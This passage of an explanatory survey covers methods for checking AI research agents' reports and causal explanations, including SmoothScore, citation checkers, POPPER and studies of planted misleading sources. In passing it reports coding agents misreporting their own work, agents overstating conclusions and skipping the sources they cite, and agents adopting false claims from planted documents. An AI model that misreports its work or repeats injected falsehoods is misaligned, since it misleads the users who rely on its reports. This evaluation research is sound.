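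Models have since become much better at using long documents. Kimi K3 has the top score, 88.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests whether models can extract and combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Detectors have also improved on some related tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that finds false statements in programming agents' reports on their own work. It has an F1 of 0.89 on unfaithful claims, compared with 0.68 for a baseline. But a few observations can settle many of those claims, such as whether a web page loads more items when the user scrolls or only when the user presses a button.

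Results on scientific claims are less encouraging. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gave models false claims along with the full study each one cited. GPT-5 rejected 33% of the claims with one prompt and 75% with another that included detailed fact-checking instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected at most 45%. These figures cover only false claims, so part of GPT-5's gain may come from rejecting more claims overall, including true ones. The models made these errors on single studies, which are far shorter than novels, so length is probably no longer the main obstacle. Deciding what the evidence as a whole supports remains hard.

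### Documents that disagree

Documents in a research literature can contradict one another, a difficulty that a novel mostly doesn't have. A verifier that accepts a claim after finding one supporting document will miss these contradictions.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead label every document separately as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones, the degree of conflict is

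$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

If one trial supports "the drug relieves pain" and five contradict it, the share of trials contradicting it is 5/6, or 0.83. On 2,293 benchmark examples, the method identified claims with evidence on both sides with an F1 of 0.94. The researchers examined 50 of its mistakes and attributed 28 to errors in the benchmark's labels.

Asking GPT-5.4 mini to be balanced made little difference to its answers. For 100 questions with conflicting sources, 51% of the claims in its answers had documents both for and against them. That share fell by one percentage point when the prompt asked for balance.

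However, counting documents gives a trial with 20 patients the same weight as one with 2,000. It also counts a document as support even if the document supports only part of the claim. For example, if all six trials found that the drug worked in moderate pain and none studied severe pain, no document would contradict "the drug relieves pain", and the conflict score would be 0.

### A search for support and a search for limits

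*Research agents* are systems that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett examine the conclusions of such reports in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They call a conclusion *smoothed* if it draws on several pieces of evidence, has at least partial support, and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their tool, SmoothScore, measures the degree of smoothing.

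One of their test questions is which of two approaches to training models on images and text looks more promising. In one approach, a model turns images into tokens and predicts the next token, as language models do with text. In the other, which Stable Diffusion uses, a model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into an image. The answer from GPT Luna 5.6, an OpenAI model with web search, was that image tokens appeared more promising for building a single general-purpose model.

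SmoothScore first extracts a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. It copies each one word for word, along with any hedges or conditions in the surrounding sentences, because dropping a condition would introduce the kind of error the method is meant to detect.

Two agents then read every document that the report cites. The support agent collects evidence for the conclusion, and the sceptic agent collects evidence that contradicts or limits it. In the paper on Emu3, a token-based model, the support agent found that Emu3 beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in a human evaluation. The sceptic agent found a table in the same paper where Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test. A checker looking for only one supporting source would have stopped at the human evaluation and missed this table.

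Next, SmoothScore sorts the evidence into *aspects*, the separate issues the conclusion depends on. A model proposes aspects for each document and then merges those that overlap. One aspect here was the performance and efficiency of the two approaches, and another was how naturally image tokens fit the way language models scale. Both Emu3 results went under performance, where a judge could compare them directly.

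Finally, GPT-5 reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and decides on the smallest correction that would make it faithful.

| Score | Correction needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, but leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

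Luna's conclusion scored 4. The evidence supported image tokens as a workable and quickly improving approach, but several cited studies found that diffusion models, or hybrids of diffusion and image tokens, scaled better and used computing power more efficiently. Luna had hedged with "appears", but under the rubric a strong alternative counts against any claim that one option is better.

### Results for seven systems

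Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 conclusions from reports on up to 125 questions in four datasets. The table shows each system's range across the datasets.

| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
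| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Some smoothed conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the original study, and others used words such as "definitively proves" for findings that were still open. A third kind combined separate results into a claim that had not been tested. One report claimed, for example, that three techniques together would let very large models run without a sharp increase in delay. Each technique can make models more efficient in some settings, but none of the cited studies had tried all three at once. A checker that split the claim into three parts could find support for each part and miss that the combination was untested.

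### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers independently scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them almost as often, at 56% and 93%. But that researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more, so a single flag from GPT-5 is a reason to reread the sources rather than proof of an error.

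The level of the scores depends heavily on the judge. The next table shows mean scores for the same 73 conclusions.

| Judge | GPT Luna 5.6 | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four judges put the systems in the same order, so the ranking is much more reliable than a figure such as "60% of claims". GPT-5 scored Luna, from the same company, more leniently than the human did and the other two systems more harshly. This could be favouritism, but Gemini 2.5 Pro put Luna further ahead of Google's own system than GPT-5 did.

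Some evidence also suggests that the agents find useful material. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports, and GPT-5 graded the revisions against criteria written by experts. Revising without new material raised the scores by about one point or less. With SmoothScore's evidence, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, at least as much as with the full documents. This shows that the evidence is relevant, but not that the smoothing scores are right.

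SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites, so a report that cites six favourable trials and ignores sixty unfavourable ones could get a perfect score.

### Will a sceptic always find something?

Almost every scientific result has exceptions, so a sceptic agent told to look for them will usually find some. If every exception raised SmoothScore, the score would measure how hard the sceptic had searched.

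To prevent this, the prompts tell the sceptic that finding no counterevidence is a common and correct outcome, and that evidence for a limitation the claim already admits does not count against it. They also tell the judge to ignore how many items each agent found and to deduct nothing for leaving out an unnecessary caveat. In one example, a report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The sceptic found 77 items and the support agent 61, but the claim scored only 2 because the report had not claimed that the method would work everywhere or replace all others.

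The overall results also count against the objection. Between 37% and 59% of Luna's conclusions scored 1, depending on the dataset. If more searching automatically produced worse scores, reports that cite more documents should score worse. Reports with more citations did tend to score worse across systems (a correlation of 0.37), but mostly because Gemini Deep Research cites by far the most documents. Among reports by the same system, the correlation was only 0.03.

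Singha Roy and colleagues did not score any reports written by people, so their results lack a comparison with good human work. If careful reviews by experts also averaged 2.5, Claude Sonnet 5's score of 2.5 would reflect the rubric more than the model. Scoring a set of respected literature reviews would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### Reading the sources

One reason for smoothing may be that the agents often don't read what they cite. On the largest dataset, Luna opened only 95 of its 496 cited documents (19%), and it opened none for 45 of its 65 reports. It worked mainly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which are rarely long enough to include a study's limitations. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited documents, although its search tool may have given it more text than the researchers could see. QUEST smoothed more than most agents even though it visited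 74% of the pages it cited, but it received only extracts that another model had selected.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited. In separate runs, they added instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, and avoid combining findings into a stronger claim. The table shows the mean score and, in brackets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more.

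| Setup | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 1.95 (29%) | 2.54 (61%) |
| Web search and instructions | 1.88 (26%) | 2.23 (44%) |
| Full documents | 1.80 (23%) | 2.38 (51%) |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52 (12%) | 1.78 (25%) |

The combination removed more than half of the seriously smoothed conclusions. Some of this gain may be shallow, since the instructions closely match the rubric and a vague conclusion is easier to support. The researchers argue that the main message usually survived, but in one of their examples it did not. The original report advised against permanently freezing parts of a model to protect what it had learned, while the revised report listed freezing as an option. The revised report was more faithful but gave a weaker recommendation.

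### Conclusions without citations

A citation checker usually checks whether a single cited source supports a claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each source separately even when a claim cites several. In its test of four commercial systems, the source fully supported the claim in between 55% and 71% of claim–source pairs.

Such checks catch real errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to existing biomedical papers and trials and found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong source. Subtle errors are harder to find. In one test in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the easy citation errors but only 52 to 83% of the hard ones. They also wrongly flagged between 5% and 52% of correct citations.

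The larger gap is that a report's main conclusions often have no citation to check. Suppose a report describes three trials, each with a reference, and then concludes, "The drug therefore relieves pain." The checker in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) discards sentences that it decides don't need a citation. A prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) explicitly exempts a "summary following already cited claims". This is a reasonable rule for where to put references, but it can leave the conclusion unchecked, even though most readers will remember that sentence.

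*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) partly addresses this by reporting both the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all claims that external evidence supports. The second measure covers claims without citations, but it adapts VeriScore, which was designed to extract statements about single events or states, so it may still miss a broad conclusion.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) instead propose that agents record, as they write, which passages support each important claim and which conflict with it. A reader could then trace "the drug relieves pain" to particular results in all three trials. The proposal covers how to build and evaluate agents, and its benefit will depend on whether the agents record the conflicts honestly.

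### Evidence that the report left out

Even a report with perfect citations can misrepresent a literature. An agent that finds a favourable study early may search for similar ones and stop before it finds unfavourable ones. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that research agents remained highly one-sided on debate questions even when they cited thoroughly.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a fixed pool of documents. Each document gets a score from −1 (strong evidence against a claim) to 1 (strong evidence for it), and the average over the whole pool is the target. Suppose the pool holds six trials of the back-pain drug, one that found relief and scores 1, and five that found no effect either way and score 0. The target is then 1/6, or about 0.17. If the favourable trial tops the search results, an agent with time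 to read one trial might choose it half the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Over many searches, the trials it reads will average 0.5.

Their correction method starts with a predicted score for every document and adjusts it according to what the agent reads:

$$\hat\theta=\bar m+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average prediction for all $N$ documents, $Y_t$ is the actual score of the document read in round $t$, and $m_t$ is its predicted score. $T$ is the number of rounds completed, out of a maximum of $K$. The agent continued to round $t$ with probability $s_t$ and chose that round's document with probability $p_t$. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach.

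In the example, suppose the prediction is 0.5 for every trial. If the agent reads the favourable one, the estimate is $0.5+0.5/(6\times 0.5)\approx 0.67$. If it reads one of the others, the estimate is $0.5-0.5/(6\times 0.1)\approx -0.33$. Each happens half the time, so the long-run average is 0.17, which is correct, but neither single estimate is close to it. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the adjustment, which makes the estimates vary less but adds some bias.

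They tested this on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with a total of 3,169 studies. When the supporting studies came first instead of the opposing ones, the average score of the studies an agent read changed by 0.24, or by 0.15 with the correction. The correction reduced the average error only from 0.174 to 0.158, but it reduced the error by 60% on searches by a publicly available agent. The method needs a complete pool and a record of the agent's choices, so a developer can use it, but someone with only the finished report cannot.

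A single omitted fact is a different problem, because the summary contains no sentence about it for a checker to examine. Readers in Kim and colleagues' study complained of omissions in 52% to 85% of the book summaries, depending on the model.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for omissions in a summary by changing a fact in its source. For example, they replace "three quarters of primary schools" with "two thirds" and calculate the summary's probability under a language model before and after the change. The probability should fall if the summary includes the original figure and hardly change if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without it, the AUC for distinguishing the two was between 0.76 and 0.83. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and adjusting for this lowered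 the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.62.

Someone also has to name the missing fact in advance. For the trial summary, they would already have to know that the drug did no better than the placebo in severe pain. A sceptic search could suggest such facts, and we could then ask a current model whether the summary mentions them. The alternatives that Karkehabadi and colleagues tested used small or older models, so their low scores (at most 0.64) do not rule out this approach.

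### Sources that mislead

A citation check will approve a false claim if the cited source makes it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily research agents adopt false claims from sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and generated documents arguing for it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and posts. They then added one of these documents to the material an agent could find. On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the document was added, and none did without it.

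Most of these agents could probably have recognised the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with web search had all rejected when checking each one on its own, and three of those models also powered agents in the experiment. The agents therefore seem to fail because of how they use sources during a long task. They may copy a finding into their notes and later treat the notes as established. Telling agents to verify their evidence, and having another agent check the finished report claim by claim, both reduced the problem without eliminating it.

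*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar weakness. In its tasks, two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but no document states that answer directly. Adding one plausible document that states a wrong answer cut the accuracy of an agent using GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points. The agent could have worked out the right answer from the records, but a single document that states a simple conclusion is easier to use. General claims usually have to be put together from scattered evidence in the same way.

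## How can a causal explanation be tested?

The strongest test is to remove the alleged cause and see whether the effect remains. When that isn't possible, a checker can work out what else should be true if the explanation is right and look for it in data. An easier check is whether the explanation uses causal words where its source reports only an association, but comparing the two texts cannot show whether the explanation is true.

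The invented back-pain trial is evidence that the drug has some effect, but it contains no evidence for the explanation that patients improved because the drug reduces inflammation. The investigators recorded pain and nausea, not inflammation.

### Causal words for an association

Researchers who study causal language sort sentences into four levels. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) lists typical words for each. The invented example sentences below describe an observational study, in which researchers record how people live without assigning them to groups.

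| Level | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Half of the adults walked every day |
| Correlational | associated with, linked with, predictor | Daily walking is associated with less back pain |
| Conditional causal | may, might, appear to, probably | Daily walking may reduce back pain |
| Causal | lead to, increase, effective in, or "can" with a causal verb | Daily walking reduces back pain |

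If a study finds that people who walk every day report less pain, walking may reduce pain, but people in less pain may also find it easier to walk. The study therefore supports the claim that daily walking is associated with less pain, but not the claim that walking reduces pain.

Wang and Yu trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to assign these levels, using 3,061 labelled sentences. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, but only after they merged the conditional causal and correlational levels, because general readers often can't tell the two apart. The merged classifier can detect when a summary changes "may reduce" to "reduces", but not when it changes "is associated with" to "may reduce".

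A checker has to compare two sentences to detect an exaggeration. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, collected 663 pairs, each containing the main conclusion of a health paper's abstract and the matching sentence from its press release. Experts had already rated the strength of each claim on a scale whose lowest level is a statement that no relationship exists. The press release's claim was stronger than the abstract's in 144 pairs, weaker in 113 and equally strong in 406.

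A model trained to compare the two sentences directly reached a macro-F1 of 0.47. Rating each sentence separately and then comparing the ratings worked better, scoring up to 0.61. (Answering "equally strong" every time would score about 0.25.) Some of this advantage comes from how Wright and Augenstein set up the task. They calculated the right answers from the experts' ratings, and a comparison can be right even when one of the model's two ratings is wrong.

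The hardest pairs for the models had one directly causal claim and one conditional claim, such as "reduces" and "may reduce". Pairs with two directly causal claims were also hard. The models did best when both claims were correlational, or when the press release exaggerated a correlational claim. These models date from 2021, and a current model may well score higher.

People also find this comparison difficult. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people label 800 pairs of findings, one from a paper and one from a news article or tweet about it. In one pair, the paper reported a correlation between unhealthy dieting and fathers' conversations about weight, while the news article suggested that talking to children about their weight could cause eating disorders. The article made a stronger kind of claim, but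 with less certainty.

The causal relation in the paper differed from the one in the news article or tweet in about 54% of the pairs. But only 14% of the news articles and 12% of the tweets presented a finding as causal when the paper reported a correlation or no relation. The annotators' agreement was just 0.21, where 0 is chance, so some of the 54% probably reflects inconsistent labels. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.58.

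Even a perfect comparison of wording would not flag the claim about inflammation. "Pain fell more on the drug than on the placebo because of the treatment" and "the patients improved because the drug reduces inflammation" are both causal sentences, so they have the same level on the scale. The second names a cause that the trial didn't study, but the scale doesn't record which cause a sentence names.

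The source may also be wrong. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits found "spin", a misleading presentation of results, in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Spin includes unjustified causal language, and a summary that copies this language is faithful to the abstract but misleading. *RIGOURATE* (2026) therefore compares a paper's claims with the passages, figures and tables in the same paper.

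A reader can also compare a claim's wording with the method that produced the result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this check to 185 claims from research on how AI models work internally. The wording of 53.5% of them (95% interval 44% to 63%) allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. For example, researchers may write that a model "encodes" some information when they have shown only that a program can read that information from the model's internal state. The paper attributes this to loose vocabulary and does not conclude that the experiments were unreliable. By this check, the back-pain trial supports a causal claim about the drug, because of the random assignment, but not one about inflammation.

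### Testing what the explanation implies

A checker with access to data can go beyond the wording. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system for this called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It starts with a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). The opposite claim, that ZAP70 does not regulate it, is the *null hypothesis*. POPPER then repeats these steps:

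1. A language model derives a prediction that data can test. For example, if ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, its activity might rise and fall with that of related genes across the body's tissues. The model also writes a null hypothesis for this test, here that the two are unrelated.
2. A model scores how relevant the test is to the main hypothesis, from 0.1 to 1, and the system discards tests with a low score.
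3. A model writes and runs code to analyse the data. The result is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if the test's null hypothesis is true.
4. The system converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It multiplies this by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit on the rate of false confirmations, the system stops and accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a maximum number.

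When the model designs a test, it sees the names and column headings of the datasets but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on which numbers already look favourable.

The conversion rule is

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

The published example matches $\kappa=0.5$, which gives $e=0.5/\sqrt{p}$. Here are three invented tests:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
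|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

For $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold is 20, so the system accepts the hypothesis after the third test. Huang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ in their experiments, which gives a threshold of 10, so the system would stop after the second test. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and lowers the product.

This is easiest to understand as a series of bets. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are typically spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average e-value is

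$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\,dp=1$$

Each test is then a fair bet that multiplies a gambler's money by $e$. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Likewise, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The system can therefore check the product after every test. However, this method requires more evidence. For example, a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20.

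In the published ZAP70 example, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The reported final product is 30.78, above the threshold of 10. The three p-values alone would give about 61, so the system seems to have counted the missing result as a p-value of 1.

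### How often POPPER is wrong

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three collections of hypotheses. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled columns in the datasets so that the claimed relationships disappeared. The table also shows results without the relevance check and results with Fisher's method in place of e-values. Fisher's method is an older way of combining p-values that assumes independent tests and a number of tests fixed in advance.

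| Hypotheses about | False ones accepted | False ones accepted without relevance check | False ones accepted with Fisher's method | True ones accepted by POPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fields, including sociology and economics | 10.3% | 13.4% | 31.1% | 63.8% |
| Genes that regulate interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 26.4% | 58.0% |
| Genes that regulate interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 17.3% | 59.1% |

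The error rate was slightly above the 10% limit in one collection, though by less than the variation between runs, and the paper describes it as below the limit in every collection. The error rate also depends on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who tested hypotheses from the same collection were about as accurate as POPPER but took nearly ten times as long. They did only 18 tasks between them, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in accuracy.

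POPPER was designed to confirm hypotheses, so it is a weak detector of wrong ones. If it accepted 60% of true explanations and 10% of false ones, and 20 of 100 explanations were false, it would fail to confirm 18 of the false explanations but also 32 of the 80 true ones. Treating every unconfirmed explanation as wrong would therefore give a recall of 90% but a precision of only 36%.

An accepted explanation can also be unreliable if most of the explanations tested are false. If only 10 of the 100 were true, POPPER would accept about 6 true explanations and 9 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest stricter procedures for testing many hypotheses at once.

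### What the guarantee does not cover

The limit on false confirmations holds only if the null hypothesis of every test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true.

A natural test of the claim that a drug relieves pain by reducing inflammation is whether inflammation fell more in the drug group than in the placebo group. But a drug could reduce inflammation and still relieve pain in some other way, such as by acting on nerves. The test would then give a very small p-value even though the explanation is wrong. Repeating it in a larger trial would strengthen the statistical evidence that inflammation fell more in the drug group, without making the explanation any more likely to be true.

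POPPER relies on a language model to exclude such tests. In a published run on whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, the model gave a score of 0.8 to a test of whether the two genes' activity is correlated across tissues. But genes that are active in the same immune cells will be correlated even if neither regulates the other. The model then gave only 0.6 to a comparison of GRAP2 activity in tissues with high and low interleukin-2 activity, and the system discarded this comparison for showing only an association. The system kept the correlation test, although the same objection applies to it.

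In the same run, another test on the same tissue data passed the relevance check. The guarantee holds only if each e-value is valid given the data already used. If two tests use the same data, one chance pattern can raise the product of the e-values twice.

The error rates don't measure how often POPPER mistakes a correlation for a cause. Shuffling a column destroys its relationship with the others, whether that relationship was causal or came from a shared cause. So most of the false hypotheses in the experiment were about variables that weren't correlated. A harder test would use pairs of genes that are strongly correlated but known not to regulate each other.

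Huang and colleagues also had a model classify 128 of POPPER's failures and checked a sample by hand. The most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), followed by choosing an ineffective test (28%) and choosing a test that did not follow from the hypothesis (17%). In one case, POPPER got a strong result about the activity of the gene RAB39A in one type of white blood cell and treated it as evidence that the gene regulates interleukin-2.

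### Removing the alleged cause

An experiment can distinguish a cause from a correlation by changing only the alleged cause. To test the inflammation claim, investigators could give the drug to people whose back pain involves no inflammation. If it works just as well for them, reduced inflammation can't be why it works, at least in that group.

Causal explanations are often easier to test in software, because engineers can run a copy of the system. Take the earlier claim that a website went offline because its database crashed. An engineer can restore the database in the copy and change nothing else. If the site comes back, that strongly supports the explanation. If it stays offline, the cause may be something else, such as an expired security certificate. Or the crash and the expired certificate may each have been enough to take the site down, so fixing only one would not bring it back.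 To check whether the crash alone is enough, the engineer can crash the database in a healthy copy and see whether the site goes offline.

Some failures happen only occasionally, so one successful run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, nine successful runs in a row would still occur about 4% of the time without any repair ($0.7^9\approx 0.04$).

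The same logic applies when a model explains its own answer, or when researchers change a model's activations to see what they do.

Researchers who evaluate model-written explanations of failures often use substitutes for this experiment. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of failures in cloud computing systems, compares each explanation's proposed cause with the known one and checks whether the path along which the failure supposedly spread exists in a graph of the system. It also uses an LLM judge to look for reasoning errors, such as unsupported causal links, events in the wrong order and contradictions.

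Comparing a model's explanation with the known cause is a good way to evaluate the model, but it can't check an explanation of a new failure, because nobody knows the cause yet. The other two scores can be computed without knowing the cause, but a valid path shows only that the failure could have spread that way, and an explanation without reasoning errors can still be wrong. In the website example, the database is connected to the site and did crash first.

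*DeFA* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It looks for the step that caused an AI agent to fail. In one example, an agent counted five films shared by two lists instead of six because it missed *Demon Slayer*. For each suspicious step, a model assesses whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have led it to succeed. *SIRCA* (2026) similarly has a model evaluate proposed repairs "without replaying agent execution".

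This takes less computation than running the agent again, and it is safer if the agent's actions affect the real world. For the missing film, the judgment is also easy, since adding one film to five gives six. But in a long task, "the agent would have succeeded if this step had been right" is itself a general claim, and the agent might well have made another mistake later. Developers could test the claim by running the rest of the task several times with the step corrected and several times with the original step.

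If no experiment is possible, a checker can at least look for rival explanations. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that investigates software failures in self-driving heavy vehicles. If the person who reported a failure suggested a cause, one model separately searches for evidence for and against that suggestion. Another model looks for alternatives, and a third traces the observed behaviour to particular parts of the code. This makes a plausible first guess less likely to determine the whole investigation.

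### Can a model check a causal explanation?

Current models can identify weak causal evidence when asked to, but when asked for advice, they often fail to mention that the evidence is weak. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. In one, companies that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted to cut meetings.

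Each model answered every scenario ten times as an academic question and ten times as a request for management advice. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as reverse causation. In a second experiment, Okumura asked for the advice again and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious answers.

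| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the user had already chosen a direction and wanted help proposing or explaining it, and only 1 of the 200 answers to those scenarios was cautious.

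The setting may matter less than these figures suggest. The academic question also told the models to consider causal relationships, so the experiment partly compares asking about causes with not asking. Doubt was also the right response to all six scenarios, so a model that doubted every causal claim would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the follow-up sentence makes models more accurate or just more sceptical. Including a few scenarios with good evidence, such as a well-run randomised trial, would answer this.

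The scoring is also less certain for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 90% of them, but all 50 were advice from Claude Opus 4.7.

In another test, *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to classify 17 medical hypotheses as true or false. Most accepted all the true ones, but none rejected more than half of the false ones. Each model classified between 9 and 14 of the 17 correctly. The reported rates are consistent with 11 true and 6 false hypotheses. If that was the split, a model that accepted every hypothesis would get 11 right. The models also had to support their verdicts with abstracts from published papers, but nearly all the abstracts they produced failed to match real ones.

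Earlier models had trouble even with simple data. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment, as it was among the severe-pain patients in the back-pain trial, and asked them to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini's median rating was about 75, and it never answered 0. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, answering 0 in about a fifth of cases. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the nonzero ratings may come from a tendency to avoid the end of the scale. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes a more abstract test, in which 17 models had to decide whether a causal claim followed from a list of correlations. They did little better than guessing.

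In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 75 datasets designed to invite mistakes about causes. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available points when it read the data directly and 43% when it wrote code to analyse them. Hints made a much larger difference. Without code, the model scored 61% on the easiest questions, which pointed out problems such as a factor to adjust for, and 18% on the hardest, which gave no hints. With code, it scored 33% on the hardest questions. As in Okumura's study, the models did better when the question directed them to the problem.

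These scores come from models that are now well out of date, so they are a poor guide to current models' abilities. But one of the methods is easy to reuse. Du and colleagues named a drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and paired each name with data in which the drink was beneficial and data in which it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right in two of the four cases. Claude's answer stayed the same when the name changed, so changing only the name would not have exposed its error. A checker needs to vary the data as well.

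## How can a description of a system's behaviour be tested?

A checker can use the description to predict what the system will do in new cases, then run those cases and count the correct predictions. A description that improves the predictions carries some information but can still be wrong, and a true description may not improve them. If the description covers a program or an agent's finished work, the checker can also run the program or read the agent's log.

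### Predicting new cases

Suppose a model describes itself as refusing a request if, and only if, the request contains the word "bomb". This example comes from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a method for training models to explain their own behaviour. The description is easy to test because it implies that the model will refuse to give a recipe for bath bombs and will answer a question about building a grenade.

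Most descriptions don't settle each case so neatly, so researchers measure how much they help. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees an input and the system's answer to it. The predictor then guesses how the system will answer a *counterfactual*, a changed version of that input. The *simulatability gain* is the rise in accuracy when the predictor also has the explanation:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}$$

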